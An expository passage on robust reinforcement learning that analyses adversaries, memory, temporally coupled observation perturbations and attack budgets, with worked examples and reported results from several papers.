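In a game with two steps, the agent guesses at each step whether the wind is from the north or the south, earns 1 if it is right, and then sees the wind. The adversary knows the agent's policy but not the results of the agent's coin tosses.

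If the wind must stay the same, the agent can toss a coin for its first guess and then guess the wind it saw. It earns 0.5 on average at the first step and 1 at the second, for a total of 1.5. No policy guarantees a higher average total, because the chances of guessing right at the first step in a north wind and in a south wind add up to 1, so one of them is at most 1/2.

If the wind may change, the guarantee falls to 1.0. The agent can secure this by tossing a coin at each step. It can't secure more, because any policy is right half the time on average across the four possible sequences of winds. At least one sequence must therefore give it 1.0 or less.

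| Wind | Toss a coin at both steps | Toss a coin, then repeat the wind seen |
|---|---|---|
| Always north or always south | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| A fair coin decides at each step | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Switches after the first step | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, a fresh coin toss sets the wind at each step. The wind can change from step to step, but the rule behind it is constant, with north always having probability 1/2. If the uncertainty set includes this rule, the guarantee against a constant adversary also falls to 1.0, because the agent can then learn nothing about the second wind from the first.

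The set that contains only "always north" and "always south" is not convex. Adding every mixture of the two makes it convex and gives the adversary a constant rule from which the agent can learn nothing useful. The same thing happens in general. Let $R(\pi,P)$ be the agent's expected discounted reward when the transitions are $P$. For a closed, convex, s-rectangular set,

$$\max_{\text{any } \pi}\,\min_{P} R(\pi,P) \;\le\; \min_{P}\,\max_{\text{any } \pi} R(\pi,P) \;=\; \min_{P}\,\max_{\text{memoryless } \pi} R(\pi,P) \;=\; \max_{\text{memoryless } \pi}\,\min_{P} R(\pi,P).$$

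The inequality holds because the agent does at least as well if it knows $P$ before choosing its policy. The first equality holds because an agent that knows $P$ faces an ordinary MDP, where memory doesn't help. The last equality is a minimax theorem, and is the step that needs convexity. Memory therefore can't raise the guarantee against a constant adversary. By the result for fixed policies, the best memoryless policy also keeps its guarantee when the adversary changes over time. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023) accordingly found in *Beyond discounted returns* that constant and history-dependent adversaries hold the agent to the same value under these conditions.

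The equivalence also depends on discounting. The same paper shows that if the agent instead maximises its long-run average reward, an s-rectangular model may have no optimal policy, and if one exists, it may need to depend on time. With sa-rectangular sets, a deterministic memoryless policy is still optimal.

### Who knows what, and when

In the wind game, the adversary chose the wind before hearing the guess. If it could choose afterwards, it would make every guess wrong and the agent would earn nothing. The guarantee is 1.5 if the adversary must pick north or south once for the whole game, 1.0 if it picks before each guess, and 0 if it picks after each guess.

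*On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2025) interprets rectangularity in terms of what the adversary sees before it chooses. An s-rectangular adversary sees the state but not the action, so it must decide in advance what would follow each possible action. An sa-rectangular adversary can respond to the action itself. In the paper's example, a shop orders stock under uncertain demand. An s-rectangular adversary can make demand depend on the current stock. An sa-rectangular adversary can also make demand low after a large order and high after a small one, which is unrealistic if customers don't know what the shop has ordered.

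An sa-rectangular adversary gains nothing by changing over time, even if its options are not convex. In the wind game, the constant rule "make the agent's guess wrong, whatever it is" already does the most damage possible.

Wang and colleagues also vary what the agent and the adversary know about the past. Each can remember the full history, track only the time step, or do neither, which gives nine pairings. The table shows how many of these pairings dynamic programming solves correctly in general.

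| Adversary's options | Agent | Pairings solved |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each state and action | Randomised or deterministic | 9 of 9 |
| Separate for each state, convex | Randomised | 9 of 9 |
| Separate for each state, not convex | Randomised | 7 of 9 |
| Separate for each state | Deterministic | 6 of 9 |

Dynamic programming always works when the adversary knows at least as much about the past as the agent does, which is true of six of the nine pairings in each row. In the other three, the agent knows more and may be able to exploit an adversary that can't respond.

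The two failures in the third row both involve a stationary adversary. In one, as in the wind game, an agent with memory learns the adversary's rule. In the other, the agent has only a clock, so it can't learn anything, but it can vary its behaviour over time so that no constant rule is bad for it at every step. In one example with $\gamma = 0.8$, the best memoryless policy guarantees 1, while an agent that takes one action at the first step, the other at the second, and a random mixture afterwards guarantees 1.2.

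Agents that can't randomise benefit even more from basing their actions on the time step. In the wind game, an agent that always guesses north earns nothing in a constant south wind. Guessing north and then south earns exactly 1 in either constant wind, and 1 on average if the wind follows any constant random rule. A changing adversary can still make both guesses wrong. Changing over time can therefore make an adversary stronger against deterministic agents, even when its options are convex. Wang and colleagues point out that this matters in fields such as medicine, where choosing a patient's treatment at random may be illegal or unethical.

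Memory can also give an adversary an advantage over one that knows only the current time step. Suppose a deterministic agent sees a coin toss before the game and guesses the wind's direction from it, north on heads and south on tails. If the adversary can't remember the toss, the agent will be right half the time, however the adversary changes the wind. An adversary that remembers the toss can make every guess wrong.

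### The price of assuming a changing adversary

Many unknown quantities in real problems are constant. A robot's designer may not know the weight of its load, but the weight stays the same throughout a delivery. Assuming that an adversary can change the weight at every step still gives a valid guarantee, because the adversary could choose to keep it constant. But the guarantee may be lower than necessary, and the policy that achieves it may ignore useful evidence about the weight.

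In the two-step wind game, this caution reduces the guarantee from 1.5 to 1.0. Over 100 guesses, the guarantee falls from 99.5 to 50, since an agent facing a constant wind risks only its first guess. Grand-Clément analyses a discounted version in which the agent can earn a reward at every second step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, memory raises the guarantee against a constant rule from 24.9 to at least 49.3, but it doesn't help against a changing one.

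Convexity can hide this difference without removing it. Suppose the wind is from the north 90% of the time, independently at each step. The agent that repeats the first wind is then right at the second step with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so it earns 1.32 in total on average, compared with 1.0 for the agent that tosses a coin twice. Both agents have a guarantee of 1.0 across all random winds whose probabilities stay constant, so a designer who compares only guarantees has no reason to prefer the agent that learns.

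For a constant adversary with non-convex options, Wang and colleagues propose that the agent first explore by trying every action in every state, then estimate the transition probabilities and follow the best policy for those estimates. The exploration lasts about $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ steps. At $\gamma = 0.9999$ this is 100 steps, while rewards remain important for around 10,000. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the average loss per step relative to the best possible policy shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other within a bounded expected time, whichever rule the adversary has chosen, so it doesn't cover an agent that could fall down a staircase while exploring.

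The opposite mistake also reduces the agent's reward. If the wind switches after the first step, the agent that repeats what it saw earns only 0.5. Wang and colleagues recommend a time-varying adversary when conditions may drift, as customer demand does from day to day, and a history-dependent one when the environment contains hidden variables or competitors who respond to the agent's past behaviour. For example, an agent that bids for online advertising may face rivals who adjust their bids after seeing its earlier ones.

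These results about the best policy assume that the agent sees the true state, so they don't directly apply to an SA-MDP, where the adversary can choose separately for each state but the agent can't.

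## Perturbations linked across time

Against a fixed memoryless agent, an adversary gains nothing from memory if its attacks don't affect which attacks it can make later. In practice, earlier interference often limits what can follow. A strong south wind rarely becomes an equally strong north wind a moment later, and an attacker who can falsify only three sensor readings has to choose which three.

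Two kinds of limit link perturbations across time. One restricts how much the perturbation may change between consecutive steps, and the other restricts the number or total size of the perturbations in an episode. Both reduce the adversary's options, so neither can make the strongest attack more damaging. But they make the strongest attack depend on earlier perturbations, and they affect how easily a learning attacker finds it.

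### A limit on the rate of change

Let $\delta_t$ be the shift that the adversary adds to the agent's observation at step $t$. Liang and colleagues call the perturbations temporally coupled if they satisfy both

$$\|\delta_t\| \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t\| \le \bar\varepsilon .$$

The first condition is the usual budget per step, and the second is the change limit. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar\varepsilon = 0.02$, the five-to-one ratio used in most of their experiments. If a reading is 0.1 too high now, it will be at least 0.08 too high at the next step. Reversing the error from $+0.1$ to $-0.1$ takes ten steps, whereas an uncoupled attacker can do it in one.

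Two shifts between $-0.1$ and $0.1$ never differ by more than 0.2. The change limit therefore has no effect once it reaches $2\varepsilon$, so the ordinary model is a special case of the coupled one. With a change limit of zero, the shift stays constant for the whole episode.

A coupled attacker has to plan ahead. Suppose a robot reaches a gate at step 20. At each of the first 19 steps, an error of $+0.1$ causes a loss of 1. At the gate, an error of $-0.1$ causes a loss of 10. No other error does any harm. An uncoupled attacker can cause a total loss of $19+10=29$. A coupled attacker that starts at $+0.1$ must begin to reverse after step 10 to reach $-0.1$ at the gate. This causes a total loss of $10+10=20$, slightly more than the 19 it would cause by staying at $+0.1$.

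The best shift at step 15 depends on the previous one. If the shift at step 14 was 0.02, the attacker is on schedule and should keep lowering the shift. If it was still 0.1, the attacker can lower it only to $-0.02$ by step 20, so it should stay at 0.1. The robot's true position may be the same in both cases.

### What the attacker tracks and the agent can't see

The attacker's problem becomes an ordinary MDP again if its state also includes the last perturbation. Against a fixed memoryless policy $\pi$, the agent's value under the strongest coupled attack satisfies

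$$V(s,\delta) = \min_{\substack{\|\delta'\|\le\varepsilon\\ \|\delta'-\delta\|\le\bar\varepsilon}} \sum_a \pi(a\mid s+\delta')\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s',\delta')\bigr].$$

For an episode budget, the state includes the number $k$ of false observations the attacker has left. Let $U(s,\hat s,j)$ be the agent's value if the attacker shows $\hat s$ now and has $j$ false observations left afterwards. Then, for $k\ge 1$,

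$$V(s,k)=\min\Bigl\{\,U(s,s,k),\ \min_{\hat s\in B(s)}U(s,\hat s,k-1)\Bigr\}.$$

The first option is to show the true state and save the budget. When $k=0$, it is the only option.

In a small discounted problem of either kind, some optimal attack is deterministic and follows the same rule at every step, provided the rule can use the enlarged state. A rule that depends only on the true state may do less damage, so Assumption 1 can weaken an adversary whose perturbations are linked across time, even against a memoryless agent.

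The two limits enlarge the problem by very different amounts. A budget of $K$ false observations multiplies the number of states by $K+1$. The other limit requires tracking the last shift to each reading. If shifts come in steps of 0.02 between $-0.1$ and $0.1$, each reading has 11 possible last shifts, and ten readings have about 26 billion combinations. For simulated robots, researchers therefore train neural networks to attack instead of solving the equation exactly.

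The agent observes neither the last perturbation nor the remaining budget. If it observed the last perturbation, it could estimate the current error to within 0.02 instead of 0.1, and if it observed that the budget was spent, it could treat every reading as accurate. Without this information, two moments that look identical to the agent may require different actions.

Even in the standard model, the agent can't see the true state. Linked perturbations add a hidden quantity that persists, so past observations contain clues about it. For example, a robot that touches a wall at a known position learns its current error exactly. If perturbations are linked, the next error must lie within 0.02 of that one, whereas an attacker without this limit can choose any permitted error. Liang and colleagues therefore treat the task as a partially observable game and give both sides networks with memory.

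### Coupled attacks on five robots

Liang and colleagues tested coupled attacks on observations with the same five simulated robots as before. They compared GRAD, their method of adding best responses to a growing set, with three baselines:

- PA-ATLA is a version of ATLA in which a director guides the uncoupled attacker.
- A modified PA-ATLA uses a coupled attacker instead.
- WocaR prepares the agent for the worst case without training a separate attacker.

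GRAD also trained against coupled attackers. For each method, the researchers trained agents with ten random seeds and reported the one with median robustness.

Under coupled attacks, GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than the strongest baseline's. GRAD's longer training may explain part of this lead, as with the mixed attacks. In attacks on actions, coupling the perturbations raised GRAD's lead on Humanoid from 17% to 40%. WocaR's agent tended to fall to one side under a coupled attack, while GRAD's kept its balance.

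A further test linked each perturbation to the average of the previous ten, so the attacker had to account for more of the past. GRAD again did best on all five robots. Its lead over the better of PA-ATLA and WocaR ranged from 5% on HalfCheetah to 36% on Humanoid.

### When a restricted attacker does more damage

Liang and colleagues also varied the change limit. A limit close to zero weakened the attacks, as expected. Against WocaR, however, attacks with a limit of 0.02 were effective, and looser limits made them less harmful, so the agent's reward rose. GRAD's reward stayed fairly steady.

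The best possible attacks can't behave this way. Every attack that satisfies a tight change limit also satisfies a looser one. If $M(\bar\varepsilon)$ is the agent's reward under the best attack with change limit $\bar\varepsilon$, then

$$\bar\varepsilon_1<\bar\varepsilon_2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad M(\bar\varepsilon_2)\le M(\bar\varepsilon_1).$$

The attackers with looser limits could have used the more damaging attack, but their training didn't find it, so their learned attacks must have been suboptimal.

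Liang and colleagues suggest that a smaller search space can make the adversary stronger if it still contains the optimal attack. The best attack itself is no stronger, but the attacker is more likely to find it. One plausible reason is that a learning attacker explores with random perturbations, which largely cancel out, like the random winds described earlier, if they can change freely at every step. The attacker then rarely discovers what a sustained push would do. Limiting how much the perturbation can change between steps makes its trial pushes last longer.

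Earlier robustness scores may therefore be too high, because any known attack gives only an upper limit on the agent's worst-case reward. Suppose an agent earns 3,000 under the strongest uncoupled attack found and 2,400 under a coupled attack with the same budget per step. Its worst-case reward against uncoupled attacks is then at most 2,400, so the published score of 3,000 is too high. Rankings may also be wrong, because an agent can score well when its weaknesses are hard to find. The same doubt applies to GRAD's steady scores.

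Evaluators can guard against this failure by training a coupled attacker first, then gradually loosening the limit and keeping the most damaging attack found so far. The reported damage then can't fall as the limit loosens, except through random variation between test episodes.

### Physical conditions that change slowly

A change limit can also apply to the agent's surroundings. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, give the example of a pendulum whose mass and length are uncertain. A standard robust MDP lets the adversary make the pendulum heavy at one step and light at the next. In their model, a list of physical parameters $\psi$ determines the transitions, and the adversary can change it by at most $L$ per step:

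$$\|\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\|\le L .$$

If the agent can observe $\psi$, the pair $(s,\psi)$ can serve as the state. The adversary then changes the parameters to $\psi+b$, where $\|b\| \le L$. Zouitine and colleagues proved that the Bellman operator for this game converges to a single solution. If the agent can't observe $\psi$, the game is partially observable, so a policy based only on the current $s$ may not be optimal and the convergence proof doesn't apply.

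For that case they proved a weaker result, a bound on how quickly the agent's worst-case value can drift. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, a total change of 0.001 per step in the transition probabilities allows the value to drift by up to 9.9 per step. The value cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative after 11 steps.

Their three algorithms differ in what the agent sees:

- Oracle-TC shows it the current state and the true parameters.
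- Stacked-TC shows it the current state, the previous state and the previous action, from which it may be able to infer the parameters.
- Vanilla TC shows it only the current state.

Zouitine and colleagues added each version to two existing methods of training against an adversary, M2TD3 and RARL. They tested the agents on the same five kinds of robot, with three physical parameters scaled to run from 0 to 1. In the main test, $L$ was 0.001, so moving one parameter across its whole range took 1,000 steps. The table gives average scores under a learned adversary, scaled so that an agent with ordinary training (TD3) scores 0 and the standard version of M2TD3 scores 1.

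| Training | What the agent sees | Based on M2TD3 | Based on RARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow changes | State and parameters | 3.07 | 2.54 |
| Slow changes | State, previous state and action | 2.10 | 1.78 |
| Slow changes | State only | 2.90 | 1.46 |
| Unrestricted changes | State and parameters | 1.39 | −0.86 |
| Unrestricted changes | State only | 1.00 | −0.08 |

Training against slow changes helped in every comparison. Agents that could see the parameters but had trained against sudden changes did much worse, so seeing the parameters didn't make up for training against an unrealistic adversary. Agents trained on randomly chosen parameters, with no adversary, scored 1.47, which is better than the standard version of either method and about the same as RARL with slow changes when the agent sees only the state.

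With M2TD3, more information usually helped. Averaged over four of the five robots, the score was 3.41 with the parameters, 2.98 with the previous state and action (Stacked-TC), and 2.62 with the current state alone (vanilla TC). On the fifth robot, Humanoid, Stacked-TC scored −1.42 and vanilla TC scored 4.02, which makes Stacked-TC's average over all five robots lower than vanilla TC's.

Training against slow changes doesn't always prepare an agent for extreme conditions that stay constant. Zouitine and colleagues also tested each agent on 1,000 fixed combinations of parameters and recorded its worst result. On Ant, the three M2TD3 agents trained against slow changes scored between −0.06 and 0.10, compared with 1 for standard M2TD3. Averaged over all five robots, vanilla TC scored 1.02, about the same as standard M2TD3.

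The researchers asked whether their test adversary was strong enough, and found that its performance had levelled off during training. This evidence is useful but not conclusive because, as the results with WocaR show, an attacker can also stop improving when its search is stuck on a mediocre attack.

### Agents with safety limits

Some agents must earn reward while keeping a safety cost low. For example, a robot may earn reward for speed and incur a cost whenever it crosses a boundary. An attacker can try to lower the reward, raise the cost, or both. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extends coupled perturbations to this setting.

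Their change limit grows during the episode according to

$$\bar\varepsilon_t=\bar\varepsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\|\delta_{t-1}\|,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Larger perturbations make the limit grow faster, and it never shrinks. With a budget of 0.1 per step, a starting limit of 0.02 and $\alpha=0.1$, a full-strength attack raises the limit by 0.01 each step. After 18 steps the limit reaches 0.2 and has no further effect. The rule therefore restricts a persistent attacker mainly at the start of an episode.

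TCRL trains a network to estimate the highest future cost an attacker could cause, and requires this estimate to stay below a safety threshold. The estimate considers every action that some observation within the per-step budget could trigger, whatever the last perturbation was. It therefore covers uncoupled attacks too, and may be too cautious for coupled ones. (The paper's training formula prints a minimum over these actions where the definition has a maximum, which would estimate the lowest cost instead.)

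Two further constraints apply to the agent's rewards. One limits the correlation between rewards at different steps, and the other limits how quickly the entropy of recent rewards can change. Xu and colleagues argue that these constraints make rewards harder for an attacker to predict. However, their test attacker chooses perturbations using the agent's value estimates, so the experiments don't test this explanation directly.

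The tests used a simulated ball and car. Each had to circle a central hazard in one task and run between two safety boundaries in another. The table shows how TCRL's agent performed without an attack, under the coupled attack, and under an uncoupled attack designed only to maximise cost.

| Task | Reward, no attack | Reward, coupled attack | Cost, coupled attack | Cost, uncoupled attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
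| Ball, circle | 669 | 709 | 3.84 | 15.56 |
| Ball, run | 1,032 | 1,155 | 1.56 | 6.62 |
| Car, circle | 161 | 177 | 2.38 | 7.58 |
| Car, run | 760 | 900 | 0.18 | 0.72 |

Under the coupled attack, TCRL had the lowest cost of the four training methods on every task. On the ball's circle task, Xu and colleagues report a cost of 25.32 for the next best method. On the car's circle task the gap was small, with TCRL at 2.38 and the next best method at 2.72.

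But the coupled attack was clearly not the worst case. The agent earned more reward under attack than without it on all four tasks. The attacker's goal was to minimise reward minus a fraction of the cost, and it could always have shown the agent the true observations. On the car's running task, that would have left the reward at 760. The attack raised the reward to 900 and caused a cost of only 0.18, so the attacker did worse on its own objective than if it had left the observations unchanged. Rewards on this task varied by only about 1, so random variation can't explain this result.

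Xu and colleagues attribute the higher rewards to the agent's cautious strategy, which lowers reward in normal conditions but helps under attack. This doesn't explain why an optimal attacker would help the agent. The uncoupled attack on cost also did more harm in all four tasks, and under it an older method, trained against that kind of attack, had lower costs than TCRL.

### Choosing when to attack

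An attacker with an episode budget has to decide when to use it. Suppose a robot has three steps left, including the current one. At each step it is equally likely to be on open floor, in a doorway or on a narrow bridge, where a false reading reduces its reward by 2, 5 or 10 respectively. The attacker sees where the robot is, and an attack doesn't affect where the robot goes next.

| Robot's location now | One attack left | Two attacks left | Three attacks left |
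|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor (loss of 2) | Wait | Wait | Attack |
| Doorway (loss of 5) | Wait | Attack | Attack |
| Bridge (loss of 10) | Attack | Attack | Attack |

To derive the table, let $W(n,k)$ be the expected loss that $k$ attacks can cause over the $n$ remaining steps. With one attack and one step, $W(1,1)=(2+5+10)/3\approx5.67$. With one attack and two steps, the attacker should strike at the first step only if the robot is on the bridge, so $W(2,1)=(10+5.67+5.67)/3\approx7.11$. With two attacks and two steps, $W(2,2)=2\times5.67\approx11.33$.

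The attacker should strike now if the immediate loss exceeds the loss that saving the attack would add later, which is $W(2,k)-W(2,k-1)$. This threshold is 7.11 with one attack left, 4.22 with two and 0 with three, so a doorway is worth attacking with two attacks left but not with one. An attacker with a single attack who follows this rule causes an average loss of 8.07 over the three steps, compared with 5.67 for one who always strikes immediately.

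Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, introduced a budget of this kind for robust MDPs. The transitions and rewards normally have known "nominal" values, but the adversary can make them deviate up to $D$ times. They motivate this limit by noting that if deviations are rare and independent, many are unlikely to occur in one episode. For example, if each of 100 steps has a 5% chance of a deviation, their general formula gives a budget of 11 to cover at least 95% of episodes, while an exact calculation gives 9.

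Mannor and colleagues distinguish two versions. If the adversary must fix the deviating states in advance, finding the best policy is NP-hard in general but tractable when only the rewards are uncertain. The problem is much easier if the adversary decides as the episode unfolds and the agent learns of each deviation after it happens. One can then work backwards from the last step with the remaining budget as part of the state, and the computation grows only in proportion to $D$. This second adversary is history-dependent in the sense used here, because it adapts within an episode.

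In a test of the second version, a shop orders stock for 100 days. About 10 customers come on a normal day, but 20 come on a rush day. A policy with a budget near the expected number of rushes did about as well as the best policy for a shop that knows how likely rushes are. Policies that ignored rushes or prepared for one every day did worse.

The shop can usually tell when a rush has happened, and the helicopter pilot in another of their examples can see a storm. But Grand-Clément points out that an agent that sees only the sequence of states can't work out how much budget remains, so it can't follow the optimal policy. This is a serious problem when the attacks are on observations, because a successful false reading may look exactly like a true one. The agent may have to stay cautious long after the attacker has used its last attack.

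Counting attacks also treats a tiny perturbation the same as a large one. Mannor and colleagues therefore also consider a version in which small deviations use only a fraction of a unit, which they solve approximately by rounding the remaining budget. For false observations, a total budget of 0.5 would allow five shifts of 0.1 or 25 shifts of 0.02. Which is better for the attacker depends on the agent. If the agent changes its action only when a reading is wrong by at least 0.05, the 25 small shifts do nothing, while the five large ones may each cause a mistake. Some formal guarantees for trained agents also use a total budget.

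## Adversaries and agents that remember

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of numbered cells, and an adversary can shift its position reading by at most one cell. If the reading is 4, the robot is in cell 3, 4 or 5. It then moves one cell to the right, so it must be in cell 4, 5 or 6. If the next reading is 7, the robot is in cell 6, 7 or 8, and only cell 6 fits both readings. An agent that remembers the first reading and its own move therefore knows it is in cell 6, although both readings were wrong, while an agent that uses only the latest reading still has three possible positions.

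Against an agent with memory, the adversary's best false reading depends on the agent's record of the episode as well as on the true state. If the second reading had been 5, for example, all three cells would have remained possible. The adversary can therefore gain from memory too, which it can't do against a fixed memoryless agent.

Remembering observations helps only if they carry some information. Han and colleagues give the example of adversaries that show state 1 whatever the true state is, so a long history of observations is as useless as a single one. Still, tasks with hidden states typically call for memory, and Zhang and colleagues used recurrent networks to provide it in some of their ATLA agents.

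### No best policy, but an equilibrium

Even with memory, no policy is best from every starting state in the three-state example, where the adversary can show any state. The proof, which Kaplowitz and colleagues published in September 2026, answers a question that Zhang and colleagues left open in 2020. A policy that was best everywhere would have to earn 100 from $S_3$ and at least 50 from $S_1$. The proof compares two episodes:

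1. The episode starts in $S_1$ and the adversary tells the truth. As long as the agent stays, it sees $S_1$ and earns nothing. To earn anything, it must at some step $n$ move with a probability above zero for the first time.
2. The episode starts in $S_3$ and the adversary shows $S_1$ at every step up to $n$. The agent has seen and done exactly the same things, so it stays until step $n$ and may then move. Moving out of $S_3$ earns nothing, so its expected total is below 100.

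Memory can't separate these episodes, because the agent's record is identical in both.

However, if the probabilities of the starting states are known and both sides remember everything they have seen and done, an equilibrium always exists. Kaplowitz and colleagues first consider episodes of fixed length with finitely many states and actions. Each player then has a finite number of plans, each of which gives a response to every possible history. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is an equilibrium in which each player draws a plan at random before the episode.

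A player with memory can get the same effect as choosing a whole plan at random by randomising at each step, because its record of past moves shows which plans it could still be following. A memoryless player can't always do this. For example, a wind adversary that draws a new direction at every step can't keep the wind blowing in one randomly chosen direction. For endless episodes, the proof takes the limit of longer and longer episodes, which works because discounting makes distant rewards negligible.

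The agent policies that belong to an equilibrium are exactly those with the highest guaranteed reward. It also makes no difference which side announces its strategy first, as long as that side keeps its random draws secret.

### Closing in on the value

To compute an equilibrium, Kaplowitz and colleagues convert the SA-MDP into a game in which only one side sees the true state. This let them adapt the method in *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2020). That method requires both players to move at the same time, whereas in an SA-MDP the adversary picks the observation before the agent acts. The conversion therefore splits each step into two half-steps. The adversary picks an observation in the first and the agent acts in the second, while the other player has only a dummy move. Discounting each half-step by $\sqrt\gamma$, and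 scaling the rewards to match, keeps the total discounted rewards the same.

The agent doesn't know the state, so the method works with its belief $b$, which gives a probability for each state. Let $V^*(b)$ be the highest reward the agent can guarantee from that belief. The algorithm keeps two estimates with

$$V_{LB}(b) \;\le\; V^*(b) \;\le\; V_{UB}(b)$$

and brings them together.

Suppose there are two states, and one agent strategy guarantees 10 from the first state and 0 from the second, while another guarantees 0 from the first and 10 from the second. If both states are equally likely, either strategy guarantees 5 on average, so 5 is a lower bound. Suppose also that the agent can't earn more than 10 from either state. Uncertainty about the state never helps the agent, so 10 is an upper bound when the states are equally likely. Analysing one step of the game at that belief might lower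 the upper bound to 6, leaving a gap of 1 between the bounds.

*Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) describes how solving a sequence of these one-step games improves both bounds. The algorithm repeatedly simulates the game from the starting belief, follows the branch where the gap between the bounds matters most, and updates the bounds at the beliefs it passes through. It stops when the gap at the starting belief is at most a chosen $\epsilon$. The lower bound then gives a strategy for the agent, the upper bound gives one for the adversary, and neither side can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating.

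### A game in which the adversary's memory matters

Kaplowitz and colleagues constructed a two-step game to show how memory can help the adversary. At the first step, the agent chooses A, which leads to state 2 or 3 with equal probability, or B, which leads to state 1 or 2 with equal probability. At the second step it can gamble or hold back. (The game has a third action at each step, but the agent never does better by using it.)

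| True state | Reward for gambling | Reward for holding back | The adversary can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 3 or 1 |

Without false observations, the agent would gamble only in state 2 and earn 1 on average.

An adversary with memory can choose which false state to show based on the agent's first move. After A, it shows state 3 whether the true state is 2 or 3, and after B, it shows state 2 whether the true state is 1 or 2. The agent learns nothing from the observation in either case, so gambling earns 0 on average and holding back earns −0.5. The agent can guarantee an average of 0 by always gambling, so the value of the game is 0.

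A memoryless adversary must show state 2 the same way after either first move. If it always shows state 2 as 3, the agent can choose B, after which only state 2 can appear as 3. If it always shows state 2 truthfully, the agent can choose A, after which only state 2 can appear as 2. The agent earns 1 in both cases.

The adversary does best to compromise. It shows state 2 as 2 or 3 equally often, always shows state 1 as 2, and always shows state 3 truthfully. An agent that chooses A then sees 2 a quarter of the time, gambles and wins 2. The rest of the time it sees 3, and the true state is twice as likely to be 3 as 2, so it holds back and loses 1/3 on average. Its expected reward is

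$$\tfrac14\cdot 2 - \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac14 ,$$

and choosing B gives the same result.

Kaplowitz and colleagues present this as a fall from 0.25 with memoryless play on both sides to 0 with memory on both sides. But the 0.25 assumes that the adversary must settle on a memoryless rule first and the agent then makes its best reply. The picture changes if one asks what the agent can guarantee when it has to commit first:

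| Who has memory | Reward the agent can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Only the agent | 0.25 |
| Only the adversary | 0 |
| Both | 0 |

To guarantee 0.25 against a memoryless adversary, the agent tosses a coin to choose between two plans. In one, it chooses A and then gambles only if it sees 2. In the other, it chooses B and then gambles only if it sees 3. If the adversary shows state 2 as 3 more often, it hurts the first plan and helps the second by the same amount. A memoryless agent can't use this mixture, because the agent has to remember its first move to know which observation to gamble on.

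More generally, a memoryless agent has the same guarantee whether or not the adversary has memory, and giving the agent memory can't lower its guarantee. In a discounted SA-MDP, the agent's guarantee is therefore at least as high when both sides have memory as when neither does. But when both have memory, the agent's return can still be lower than it would be against an adversary limited to one memoryless rule, as it is here.

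### Freeway and the limits of exact solution

Giving both the agent and the adversary memory helped the agent in the Atari game Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Kaplowitz and colleagues considered the first 12 decisions, each lasting 30 frames. In the standard game, the best sequence of actions didn't depend on the observations, so false observations did no harm. The researchers therefore made the game start at random from one of two similar screens, each of which the adversary could make look like the other.

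The agent earned 0.857 without an adversary, 0.759 when both sides were memoryless and 0.817 when both had memory. Giving both sides memory recovered about 59% of the loss. The solver bounds the result with memory between 0.8166 and 0.8169, but the memoryless result is only an approximation, so the size of the gain is less certain.

The two games differ in how long the adversary can hide the truth. In the two-step game, the adversary can make every observation uninformative after either first move, so memory doesn't help the agent. In Freeway, according to Kaplowitz and colleagues, memory helps the agent detect manipulation. They note that in theory memory could either help or hurt the agent.

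Exact solutions are practical only for short episodes because the number of possible histories multiplies with every step. The researchers timed their solver on randomly generated games with four actions.

| Steps | States | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | under 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 743 | 0.08 seconds |
| 6 | 12,263 | 1.5 seconds |
| 8 | 196,583 | 52 seconds |
| 10 | 3.1 million | 37 minutes |

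Going from 8 steps to 10 multiplied the time by about 42. At that rate, 12 steps would take about a day and 14 steps about six weeks. Freeway's 12 decisions took only two seconds because many of its histories lead to equivalent situations, which the researchers merged. Episodes for simulated walking robots can last 1,000 steps, so researchers need approximate methods.

### Acting on the worst possibility

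Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, give the agent a simpler kind of memory. It keeps a set $M_t$ of all the true states that are consistent with the episode so far, without assigning them probabilities. After action $a_t$ and a new observation $\hat s_{t+1}$, the set becomes

$$M_{t+1} = \{\,s' : p(s'\mid s,a_t)>0 \text{ for some } s\in M_t\,\}\;\cap\; B(\hat s_{t+1}).$$

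The first part contains every state the agent could have reached, and the second contains every state close enough to the observation. The robot in the corridor did this same calculation. If the agent knows the possible transitions and the adversary's limit, the set contains the true state whatever strategy the adversary follows.

The agent then chooses the action with the best worst case:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \min_{m\in M_t} Q(m,a),$$

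where $Q(m,a)$ is its estimate of future reward after action $a$ in state $m$. Suppose a robot may be in a hallway or at the top of a staircase. Driving forward is worth 10 in the hallway and −50 at the stairs, while turning back is worth 3 and 2. The robot turns back, because the worst case is then 2 instead of −50. If its earlier readings rule out the stairs, it drives forward.

Sun and Zheng use the same worst-case rule when they train the estimates $Q$, so the method is pessimistic both when it learns and when it acts. Training may not converge, but they proved a bound on how much worse the agent does than an optimal agent that nobody attacks. The bound is proportional to the adversary's budget, with a factor of $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)^2$. That factor is 19,900 at $\gamma=0.99$, so the bound is rarely informative.

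Large tasks have too many states to list. For tasks with numerical observations, Sun and Zheng trained a recurrent network to generate a set of likely states from the history. For Atari games, they used a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images, to turn each altered screen into several plausible clean ones close to it. The diffusion model doesn't use the history.

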